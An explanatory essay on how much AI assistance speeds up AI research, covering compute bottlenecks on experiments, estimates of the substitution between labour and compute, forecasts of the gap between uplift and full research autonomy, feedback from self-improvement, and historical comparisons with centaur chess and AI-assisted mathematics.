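AI that does 90% of researchers' work can make them ten times as fast, but AI progress may speed up far less because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. How much it speeds up depends on how well extra labour can substitute for scarce experiment compute. If labour is a poor substitute, full autonomy could arrive before progress speeds up much.

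### Why faster researchers still wait

Suppose a researcher spends four days designing, coding and analysing an experiment that takes three days to run. If AI cuts the researcher's four days to a tenth, the whole cycle falls from 7 days to 3.4, so the work goes about twice as fast. The researcher could start other experiments while waiting, but only if the company has spare chips. If the chips are always in use, writing experiments faster mostly lengthens the queue.

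Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main limit on how much abundant AI labour would help. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. Linch (2026) similarly argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast.

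Experiments already take up most of the computing power that companies devote to development. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs.

Automated researchers need chips to run on as well as chips for their experiments, and a chip cannot do both at once. Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run the researchers. The large multipliers in such models therefore measure how much research labour a company would have, without accounting for the chips needed to test the results.

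### Labour and compute in one equation

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. The simplest one for AI research has the Cobb-Douglas form:

- Rate of algorithmic progress = labour^α × (experiment compute)^(1 − α)

The labour exponent, α, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how strongly progress responds to labour. If α is 0.5, quadrupling either labour or experiment compute doubles the rate of progress. If experiment compute keeps growing as it would have without AI, a labour multiplier of m makes algorithmic progress m^α times as fast.

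| Labour exponent (α) | Speed-up of algorithmic progress if researchers are 10 times as fast | If they are 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.35 | 2.2 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.12 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

In the Cobb-Douglas form, enough labour can always make up for a lack of chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the opposing worry, that beyond some point progress cannot speed up any further without more computing power. A more general form allows for this:

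- Rate of algorithmic progress = ((1 − γ) × labour^ρ + γ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight of experiment compute. The substitution parameter, ρ, works as it did for research tasks, but now describes how well labour can replace compute. Studies often report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is 1, the equation becomes Cobb-Douglas.

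The table gives both inputs equal weight and holds experiment compute at its usual level.

| σ | ρ | Speed-up if researchers are 10 times as fast | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | No limit |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.33 | −2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If σ is 0.5, researchers who worked a million times as fast would still not quite double the rate of algorithmic progress.

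### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how AI companies divided their resources between staff and chips. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Over that decade, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying far more compute per employee, while one that needs the two in fixed proportions should buy only slightly more, if any. In Whitfill and Wu's method, σ is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute.

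One of two estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute uses raw compute, counting all research compute equally whatever the size of the company's largest models. It put σ at 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes.

The frontier-experiments version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. It calculates the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run by dividing its research compute by the compute used for training. If both amounts grow tenfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. This version gave a σ of −0.10. In theory, σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

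The answers differ because the cost of an experiment depends on its size. Computing power became cheaper per unit, but frontier models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages.

The disagreement persisted when Whitfill and Wu used only part of the data. Using only observations from 2020 onwards gave estimates of 1.49 for raw compute and −0.77 for frontier experiments. Using only DeepMind, which had the best wage data, gave 2.30 and −0.01. However, changing how they calculated the price of compute lowered the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, just on the complements side.

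The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies nine times as much spending on research compute as on training compute, though it may define the categories differently. Using the wrong ratio could change either result only if the true ratio changed over time.

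The problem is worse for the frontier-experiments version. With a constant ratio, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in the data, so the estimate depends entirely on how staff numbers changed with prices and training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong.

Neither number is therefore a good basis for a forecast. The study is more useful for identifying the main question in the dispute, whether experiments have to grow with frontier models to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. In a July 2026 note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote that the evidence for an experiment bottleneck, or for several other possible bottlenecks, was not overwhelming.

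### Getting more from the same chips

Researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the computing power for one full-size experiment is enough to run a thousand tests. But as full-size models grow, tests at a thousandth of their size grow too, so small tests don't remove the limit in the frontier-experiments version. To remove it, AI would have to help researchers learn from ever smaller fractions of the full size.

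Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve such predictions, but note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at larger scales. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when trained with a lot of compute but relatively small gains when trained with little. A company that judged it only by small experiments might have undervalued it.

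Choosing experiments better also saves compute. If one experiment in ten produces a useful result, and better choices raise that to one in five, the company learns as much as if it had doubled its experiment compute. This gain is limited, because even perfect choices could raise the yield only tenfold.

More efficient code eases the limit on experiments in some cases. Chan and colleagues point out that better algorithms do not solve the problem by themselves if they reduce the compute needed for training and experiments by the same factor. The company can then train a more capable model on the same chips, but its experiments have to scale up with that model. Reducing the compute used only for experiments does help, for example when an agent finds a bug before a run starts or stops a hopeless run early.

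Some research needs few large experiments. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that takes little computing power to check, such as making finished models run faster, than with designing new model architectures. A shortage of chips could therefore hold back one part of research while others speed up.

Companies can also buy more chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. Outsiders cannot tell from these totals how many chips went to experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public to follow. One is compute allocation, which could help if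 companies report experiments separately.

### Estimating the labour exponent

A company's spending gives a rough estimate of α. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company gets the most research it can for its money, each input's share of spending equals its exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If most of the rest went to computing power, α would be about a third, near the top of the range of 0.12 to 0.35 in Kwa's model. Cotra uses 0.5 for simplicity, and Greenblatt's model uses 0.55.

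Labour's share of spending probably understates how much AI assistance helps. Companies may want more top researchers than they can find, so they may spend less on labour than it is worth to them. The share also reflects the value of adding researchers, which is lower than the value of making each one faster.

Companies could measure α more directly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, or varying AI labour instead of human labour, which would be cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

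A manager's answer to the question about researchers converts into the exponent α. If doubling the researchers would bring 41% more progress, α is 0.5. An answer of 27% gives 0.35, and 9% gives 0.12. Asking about ten times as many researchers would also help to detect a ceiling. If α is 0.5, the Cobb-Douglas form predicts 3.2 times as much progress, so a much lower answer would suggest that labour and compute are complements.

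### Cotra's inference from doubled progress

Cotra works backwards from the pace of progress at Anthropic to how much faster its researchers must be working. The argument has four steps:

1. AI has roughly doubled the rate at which Anthropic's models improve. Cotra takes this from METR's assessment.
2. Better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, algorithmic progress has to be three times as fast. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, it has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
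3. If α is 0.5, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, which gives a labour multiplier of 4 to 9.
4. Easy improvements now run out sooner, while the staff is still growing at roughly the old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the multiplier at perhaps 10.

Published growth rates give similar results for the second and third steps. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms become three to ten times as efficient each year. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.7 to 3.4 times as fast, which would require a labour multiplier of 7 to 11.

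The labour exponent affects the answer much more. In general, the labour multiplier is the speed-up of algorithmic progress raised to the power 1/α.

| Labour exponent (α) | Labour multiplier if algorithmic progress is 2 times as fast | If it is 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.35 | 7 | 23 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 81 |
| 0.12 | 320 | 9,500 |

The bottom row is hard to believe, since Anthropic's staff estimate that AI speeds them up by a factor of about 12. If they are right and AI has made algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, α lies between 0.28 and 0.44. This range for α relies on an emoji poll, but at least it doesn't depend on how companies divide their spending.

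The first step of Cotra's argument is also open to doubt. In a November 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement has therefore doubled once, and Anthropic's doubling may have come from adopting the same training technique later.

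METR's view that AI caused most of the rise counts against this explanation, but outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence behind that view. A forecaster can allow for this doubt by starting from a progress multiplier of 1.7, the central estimate based on METR's figures, instead of 2. If algorithms used to contribute at least half of progress, they would now be improving 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast. With α at 0.5, the labour multiplier would be about 3 to 6, before adjusting for ideas becoming harder to find.

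More compute for experiments would also lower the labour multiplier needed. Tadepalli expects that Anthropic gave its faster researchers more of it. If α is 0.5, doubling that compute relative to its earlier growth path would halve the multiplier, from 4–9 to 2–4.5. Cotra's figure of 10 is therefore possible, but towards the high end unless α is well below 0.5. For α near 0.5, a range of about 3 to 10 fits the evidence better.

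### How scarce compute can reverse the order

A forecaster can combine the labour exponent, α, with Amdahl's law to find how much research AI must automate before progress visibly speeds up. For example, if α is 0.25, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes a labour multiplier of 2^4, or 16. To reach that multiplier, AI must automate all but a sixteenth of the work, so the automated share, f, is about 0.94.

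The table extends this to overall progress, using Anthropic's example in which algorithms and training compute contribute equally. Algorithmic progress then has to be three times as fast to double overall progress, and five times as fast to triple it.

| Labour exponent (α) | f needed to double algorithmic progress | f needed to double overall progress | f needed to triple overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
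| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| 0.12 | 0.997 | 0.9999 | Above 0.9999 |

If a forecaster treats f = 0.99 as autonomy, overall progress doubles before autonomy if α is above 0.24, and after it if α is lower. For a tripling, the threshold is 0.35. On Kwa's curve for rising automation, with its difficulty at the midpoint and steady growth in effective compute, algorithmic progress doubles 3.9 years before autonomy if α is 0.5 and 2.1 years before if α is 0.25. If α is 0.12, it doubles 1.3 years after autonomy.

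If the exponent α is low, researchers would notice a large speed-up in their own work while a capabilities index hardly moved. At f = 0.99 and α = 0.12, they would work 100 times as fast, but algorithms would improve only 1.7 times as fast.

Once AI could do all the research, the company could add AI researchers until it ran short of chips. If α is 0.12 and the AI researchers supplied 1,000 times as much labour as the old staff, algorithmic progress would be 2.3 times as fast. If labour and compute are strong complements, the speed of progress might never double without more chips. Forethought estimated that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. Only at the low end of that range would full automation bring little acceleration.

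A complete reversal of the order is unlikely at Anthropic, whose pace has roughly doubled while people still direct the research. If AI caused most of that rise, α cannot be close to 0.12. Part of the order could still reverse later, because extra labour helps less and less when labour and compute are complements.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and labour has a weight of 0.8. Researchers who are six times as fast would then make algorithmic progress three times as fast, so overall progress would double when f reached 0.83. Tripling overall progress would require algorithmic progress to be five times as fast, which no amount of labour could quite achieve. The company could therefore reach autonomy and still have to wait for more chips before its overall progress tripled.

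Scarce compute could also delay autonomy, because it makes research taste more valuable. If one in 20 of an agent's ideas is good, it must run four times as many experiments to match a researcher with one good idea in five. If the company lacks the chips for the extra experiments, replacing the researcher with the agent cuts the number of good ideas by three-quarters, and the company would probably fail Cotra's 25% test. A forecaster who expects a severe chip shortage should therefore assume a lower labour exponent and expect people to keep choosing the experiments for longer.

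## Allowing for faster research speeding up automation itself

Kwa's curve for rising automation gives a centaur phase of 2.7 to 7.5 years if effective compute keeps growing at a steady rate. That range doesn't account for uplift speeding up automation, which is the main argument that autonomy will follow uplift closely. If automating the remaining tasks would take five years at the old pace, a progress multiplier of 2 cuts that to two and a half years, and a multiplier that keeps rising cuts it further.

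The argument works only if faster progress reaches the tasks that still need people, and there is some evidence that it does. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of how well people and Claude make decisions in AI research. Mythos Preview beat the people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The comparison covered decisions about next steps, not whole research programmes.

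### Dividing human years by the speed-up

Kokotajlo and Lifland turned the feedback argument into a forecasting method for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. To estimate the time between two milestones, they first ask how long people would take to get from one to the other without help from AI or extra computing power. They then divide that time by how much AI speeds up software progress, a factor that grows as AI approaches the second milestone.

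For example, they estimate that people alone would need about four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman AI researcher, and that AI would make software progress 5 times as fast at the start of this gap and 25 times as fast at the end. The gap would therefore take between about two months (four years divided by 25) and almost ten months (four years divided by 5). The table splits the gap into four equal parts and raises the speed-up by the same factor each time.

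| Part of the gap | Time for people alone | Average speed-up | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 year | 6.1 | 2.0 months |
| Second | 1 year | 9.1 | 1.3 months |
| Third | 1 year | 13.7 | 0.9 months |
| Fourth | 1 year | 20.4 | 0.6 months |

The total is just under five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own simulation gave a median of 0.3 years, or about four months. Their median is shorter mainly because they allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher, in which case there would be no gap.

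The inputs are partly guesses. The four-year figure combines several cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought people would need about two years if the AI lacked only skills that new training exercises could teach with little computing power. They thought people would need about five years if the exercises took far more computing power or if the missing skill required a scientific advance.

To estimate the 25-fold speed-up, they imagined a company whose staff all worked 30 times as fast. Informal polls of researchers suggested that a shortage of computing power would limit the speed-up in progress to about 7-fold. They then adjusted for having 30 times as many workers, for every worker being as good as the company's best, and for the blind spots that copies of one AI would share, which brought the figure to 26. Another method, which multiplied separate sources of speed-up, gave 417, but they set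 that result aside because it felt too high. In December 2025 they added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

A forecaster can use the same method with different inputs. If people alone would need T years and the speed-up rises from a to b, the gap lasts T × (1/a − 1/b)/ln(b/a) years. The table compares Kokotajlo and Lifland's speed-ups with more cautious ones. A speed-up of 2 is roughly what METR's figures imply for Anthropic's algorithms today, and 8 is Forethought's median estimate for full automation.

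| Time for people alone | Speed-up stays at 2 | Rises from 2 to 8 | Rises from 5 to 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.0 years | 0.5 years | 0.2 years |
| 4 years | 2.0 years | 1.1 years | 0.4 years |
| 10 years | 5.0 years | 2.7 years | 1.0 years |

Another difficulty with the shortest gaps is that four months leaves time for only one main training run of today's length. Chan and colleagues mention that companies could get around this by improving the same model with further training after its main run, or by making training more efficient. There is no direct evidence of how much either would help.

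### Diminishing returns

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for this when estimating the next gap, between the superhuman AI researcher and one vastly better than any person. They assume that each doubling of total research to date improves AI researchers by the same factor. In their main example, people need 10 years of research to create an AI as good as a company's median researcher and 5 more to reach the superhuman one, so total research grows by a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5, from 15 years to about 34.

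People alone would therefore need 19 years to cross the second gap, nearly five times as long as the first. But by then AI would be speeding up software progress 25-fold, rising to 250-fold, so crossing it would also take about 0.3 years. In this example, the speed-up grows fast enough to offset the diminishing returns.

Whether that would happen depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so its research effort doubles. But the next improvements are harder to find, so keeping up the same pace takes more effort. If r is 1, the doubled effort is just enough to keep the pace steady. If r is above 1, it is more than enough, and progress speeds up. If r is below 1, it is not enough, and progress slows down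 even though AI does all the work.

Chan and colleagues use an equation much like Kwa's, where S is software efficiency and E is research effort:

- Rate at which S rises = E^λ × S^(1 − β)

Here λ sets how much extra effort helps, β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find, and r is λ/β. After full automation, E grows in proportion to S, so the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(λ − β).

Chan and colleagues base their values of λ and β on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. On average λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software efficiency makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 3.4 and the third about 2.6, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months.

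The table keeps β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and varies r.

| r | Effort needed to keep up the pace when software efficiency doubles | Pace after full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | Halves in 2.5 years |
| 1 | 2 times | Stays the same |
| 1.05 | 1.9 times | Tenfold in about 10 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | Tenfold in 2.6 years |
| 1.4 | 1.6 times | Tenfold in 1.4 years |
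| 1.9 | 1.4 times | Tenfold in 9 months |

When r is near 1, a small error in it changes the result completely, and the estimates are imprecise. In two of the three subfields, the 90% interval extends well below 1. The true value could be lower than the central estimates because computing power grew quickly in the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers' effort may have come from better or more numerous chips. It could be higher because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. Ho and Whitfill also measured effort by counting how many people published papers, which could bias their estimates of r in either direction.

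The 17-month figure also depends on progress starting from today's pace and on neither chips nor data running short. If full automation immediately made software progress eight times as fast, the further tenfold rise would take about two months.

A forecaster needs r mainly to predict what happens after autonomy. It helps little in predicting when autonomy will arrive, because until then doubling software efficiency does not double research effort.

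### While people still do part of the research

With a fixed staff and no help from AI, software progress would gradually slow. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), that found past software progress too weak to sustain itself without such help. The centaur phase lies between this case and full automation, because each software improvement adds to research effort but does not double it.

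Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback has to be before progress accelerates by itself, with human staff and computing power held fixed. Their calculation has three links:

1. More research effort improves algorithms. Both have been growing about threefold a year, so they take the return to research, which plays the role of r, to be 1.
2. Better algorithms raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Doubling their efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
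3. A more capable model adds to research effort. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, which means about 15% more for each point.

They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. If Anthropic's staff now get four times as much done, as they reported in March 2026, each point has raised their output by about 9%. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by only about 50%.

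The 9% figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think staff overestimated their speed-up, and the figure doesn't account for the limit on chips for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, four times the labour gives only twice the research effort, which lowers the figure to 4.4% a point. But the 9% is an average over a period when AI became much more useful towards the end, so the latest points may have added more than earlier ones.

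The threshold is also uncertain. If the return to research were 1.39, the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, each point would have to add only 11%. If the return were 1.9, each point would have to add only 8%, and the feedback might already be strong enough. The comparison is rough because the studies measure research effort differently. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains had not reached the threshold by September 2026 but were probably approaching it. They base this on Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, so their conclusion does not independently support it.

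Autonomy could arrive soon even if the feedback never passes this threshold, because companies keep adding staff and chips. In Kwa's model, for example, the feedback is self-sustaining only if α × v × f exceeds β, where α is labour's exponent, v is the steepness of automation and f is the share automated. Within Kwa's ranges, α × v × f never rises above 0.23 and β is never below 0.3, so the acceleration would always die out if staff and chips stopped growing. The model still has a median date of 2032 for AI doing 99% of the research.

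### The case that the feedback is weak

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam expects very fast progress compared with other technologies, but no sudden jump to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at every kind of thinking). The reasons include sharply diminishing returns and the exponentially growing resources that companies already need to keep up the pace. Naam thinks better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing.

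For example, according to OpenAI, the share of its research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold over six months. Its models did not improve anything like 100 times as fast. But the share may have started very small, in which case even a 100-fold rise would have added only modestly to total research effort.

Naam draws on Cunningham and colleagues' model but is much more pessimistic than their comparison of 9% with 15% suggests. In their model, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times would mean that all 16 ECI points together had multiplied research effort by only about 1.3 to 1.6.

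METR's assessment, published some weeks after Naam's essay, suggests a larger rise at Anthropic. Its central figures imply that AI has made the company's algorithms improve 1.7 to 2.4 times as fast. If research effort rose by the same factor over 16 points, each point raised it by 3% to 6%, and the feedback is about 3 to 5 times too weak to reach the threshold. If nearly all the rise came with the most recent eight points, each of those raised it by 7% to 12%, which is much closer to the threshold.

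The assessment also undermines Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration. Naam had acknowledged that he could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay, was agnostic about its conclusion because it rests on many assumptions.

*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) had taken a similar position in March. Lambert accepted that AI was helping to improve itself and expected at least a year of rapid progress, but not a fast takeoff.

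Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the assessment makes one link in the feedback loop, from more capable models to more research labour, look much stronger than before. The link from labour to total research effort looks only slightly stronger, because scarce chips could still cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms may also work well only at larger scales, in which case progress would depend on training compute continuing to grow.

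Davidson also replies to people who doubt that AI caused the faster progress. If AI did not add much labour, something else must explain the rise, possibly that research effort produces more progress than forecasters had assumed. That would strengthen the feedback at a different point. But faster hiring or faster growth in experiment compute, which some of METR's critics suspect, could explain the rise instead. Davidson finds the evidence for accelerating progress far from overwhelming and writes that it "could still go either way".

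### Extrapolating to superintelligence within a year

According to Cotra, if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra starts from a labour multiplier of about 10 and expects it to keep rising as models improve. Mowshowitz likewise writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away.

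A simplified calculation shows how quickly such an acceleration builds up. Davidson notes that while AI was adding so much research labour, Anthropic's models made about as much progress as they would have made in two years at the old pace. Suppose this progress raised the progress multiplier from 1 to 2, and that each further two years' worth of progress at the old pace doubles it again.

| Progress multiplier | Progress at the old pace | Time taken |
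|---|---|---|
| Rises from 2 to 4 | 2 years' worth | 8.7 months |
| Rises from 4 to 8 | 2 years' worth | 4.3 months |
| Rises from 8 to 16 | 2 years' worth | 2.2 months |

Six years' worth of progress takes 15 months. Each later doubling of the pace takes half as long as the one before, so in theory the pace becomes infinite after about 17 months. Physical limits would prevent that, but even limited feedback would save time. If the multiplier levelled off at 4, the same progress would take 21 months, compared with three years if it stayed at 2.

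The starting figures also matter. If AI has raised the pace of progress only 1.7-fold, and each further two years' worth of progress multiplies it by 1.7 again, six years' worth takes 21 months even with no limit. Outsiders can't determine which starting figure is correct without the evidence Anthropic redacted.

The extrapolation also assumes that the remaining research tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones, and that neither diminishing returns nor scarce chips will offset the gains from the extra labour. One year of faster progress is weak evidence for either assumption. For example, a company can gain a lot from automating coding and then find that the next gain depends on research taste.

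Reaching superintelligence takes more than fast progress in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to begin in narrow skills, such as programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. AI could use those skills to improve algorithms while improving much more slowly at work that has no clear measure of success. They add that one of these improvements, such as an algorithm that learns from very few examples, might then spread the gains to other skills.

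The extrapolation also holds only if nobody deliberately slows progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026. Governments could also restrict AI research itself.

Despite these doubts, other forecasters also took METR's figures as a reason to expect autonomy sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

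### How much feedback shortens the gap

A forecaster can add feedback to Kwa's curve by dividing its durations by the progress multiplier. The table does this for the period in which f rises from 0.9, where researchers are ten times as fast, to 0.99. Forethought's median estimate is that full automation would make software progress 8 times as fast. That corresponds to an overall multiplier of 4.5 if algorithms and training compute contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate.

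| Difficulty of the last tenth of the work | No feedback | Multiplier stays at 2 | Multiplier rises from 2 to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 1.4 to 3.9 years | 0.7 to 2.0 years | 0.5 to 1.3 years |
| v halves at f = 0.9 | 2.8 to 7.9 years | 1.4 to 4.0 years | 1.0 to 2.7 years |

These durations are probably somewhat too short, because Kwa's growth rates for January 2026 already include some uplift. But with a multiplier of 2, this stretch should still take about half as long as it would without feedback. Whether the multiplier then keeps rising changes the duration by about a third, while the difficulty of automating the last tenth can change it severalfold.

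## Comparing with chess and mathematics

The centaur phase could last a few months or several years, depending on how strong the feedback is and how hard the last tasks are. A forecaster can check such estimates against fields where AI has already gone from helping experts to outperforming them. Chess has the longest record and mathematics the most recent, and they suggest very different lengths for the phase.

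### Centaurs in chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each had a PC at hand, a format Kasparov called Advanced Chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) explains that computers were good at what people did badly, and vice versa, so a team might play better than either alone. The match was drawn 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but in León the computers caught both players' tactical mistakes.

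From 2005, online "freestyle" chess tournaments admitted any mixture of people and computers. Players called a team of both a centaur. In the 2005 event, these teams dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. A pair of amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters with better machines. Kasparov credits the pair's skill at getting their computers to look deeply into positions, which mattered more than superior knowledge of chess.

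It is hard to give one date when chess programs, known as engines, overtook the best players. Deep Blue won only one short match, and Kasparov drew two matches against commercial engines in 2003. Engines then won decisively in 2005 and 2006, and nobody has staged a major match between an engine and a top player since.

It is even harder to date when human partners stopped being useful. The best evidence is *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which compares 850 performances by freestyle entrants with 849 by engines alone in games from 2005 to 2008, using a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate the moves. The freestyle entrants chose the 2013 engine's top-ranked move more often, taking 85 of the top 100 places on that measure, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'. Many of the engine games had longer time limits, which may have hidden a small human advantage. People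 may still have been adding something by 2008, but probably not much. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, an engine came first and the best centaur came third.

| Event in chess | Earliest plausible date | Latest plausible date |
|---|---|---|
| Computers can help the best players | 1994 | 1998 |
| Computers alone overtake people alone | 1997 | 2006 |
| A human partner stops adding strength | 2008 | 2017 |

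The centaur phase in chess therefore lasted between 10 and 23 years. The 1994 start date comes from Kasparov's judgement that computers were too weak before then to be interesting opponents. Computers might have helped with tactics even earlier, which would make the phase longer.

People working with chess engines could still improve on the engines' play for somewhere between 2 and 20 years after engines had overtaken them. This period roughly corresponds to the step Cotra describes as going from parity to supremacy, which Cotra expects to take about a year in AI research. A forecaster who had treated Deep Blue's victory as the end of the human role in chess could have been wrong by two decades.

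### Why AI research might not follow chess

Programmers, not earlier engines, designed the chess engines of that period, so progress depended on human speed and lacked the feedback present in AI research. Computer chess also had less money. Kasparov recalls that IBM shut down its project after the 1997 match and that other chess computing projects lost their sponsors. AI companies spend billions of dollars a quarter on computing power and gain a good deal by removing a slow human step. These differences suggest that the phase will be shorter in AI research than it was in chess.

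On the other hand, the rules of chess stay the same and every game has a clear result. Unlike in chess, automating one part of AI research creates new kinds of work for people. This suggests that the period in which AI assists human researchers will last longer than the equivalent period in chess.

People have drawn opposite lessons from chess. avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, summarised the pseudonymous writer Gwern's view that no useful team of person and machine (a "centaur") would last more than ten years, because the person would soon be only a liability. A commenter objected that one cannot generalise from games with limited options and full information. Gwern replied that, by that reasoning, Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should not have generalised from chess when centaurs were still winning. The objection is sound, but it counts equally against using chess to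 predict a long partnership. Ten years is also at the bottom of the range for how long centaurs stayed useful in chess.

### A much faster change in mathematics

In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the pseudonymous dynomight (2026) recalls that language models were "interesting toys" for research mathematics in summer 2025, sometimes useful by early autumn, and astonishing by early 2026. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao still found it awkward to fit AI into existing ways of working. At an event hosted by OpenAI, he compared this to having cars while the roads were still built for horses.

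By autumn, AI was finding many proofs with hardly any human input. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the papers fall into 372 groups of results and that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

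If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded about 9% of the time. That would be a poor rate if a person had to check every result. But OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. With a check that makes no mistakes, a failed attempt only wastes some computing power. At the same 9% success rate, the imperfect checker described earlier, which accepts 90% of good results and 20% of bad ones, would accept about two false results for every real one.

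People were still leading some of the most important work. In September, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released proofs that solutions to several equations of fluid flow can "blow up", or break down in a finite time, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) noted that the arguments contained significant AI input and built on an approach by other mathematicians, and that Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks reworking them into an acceptable form.

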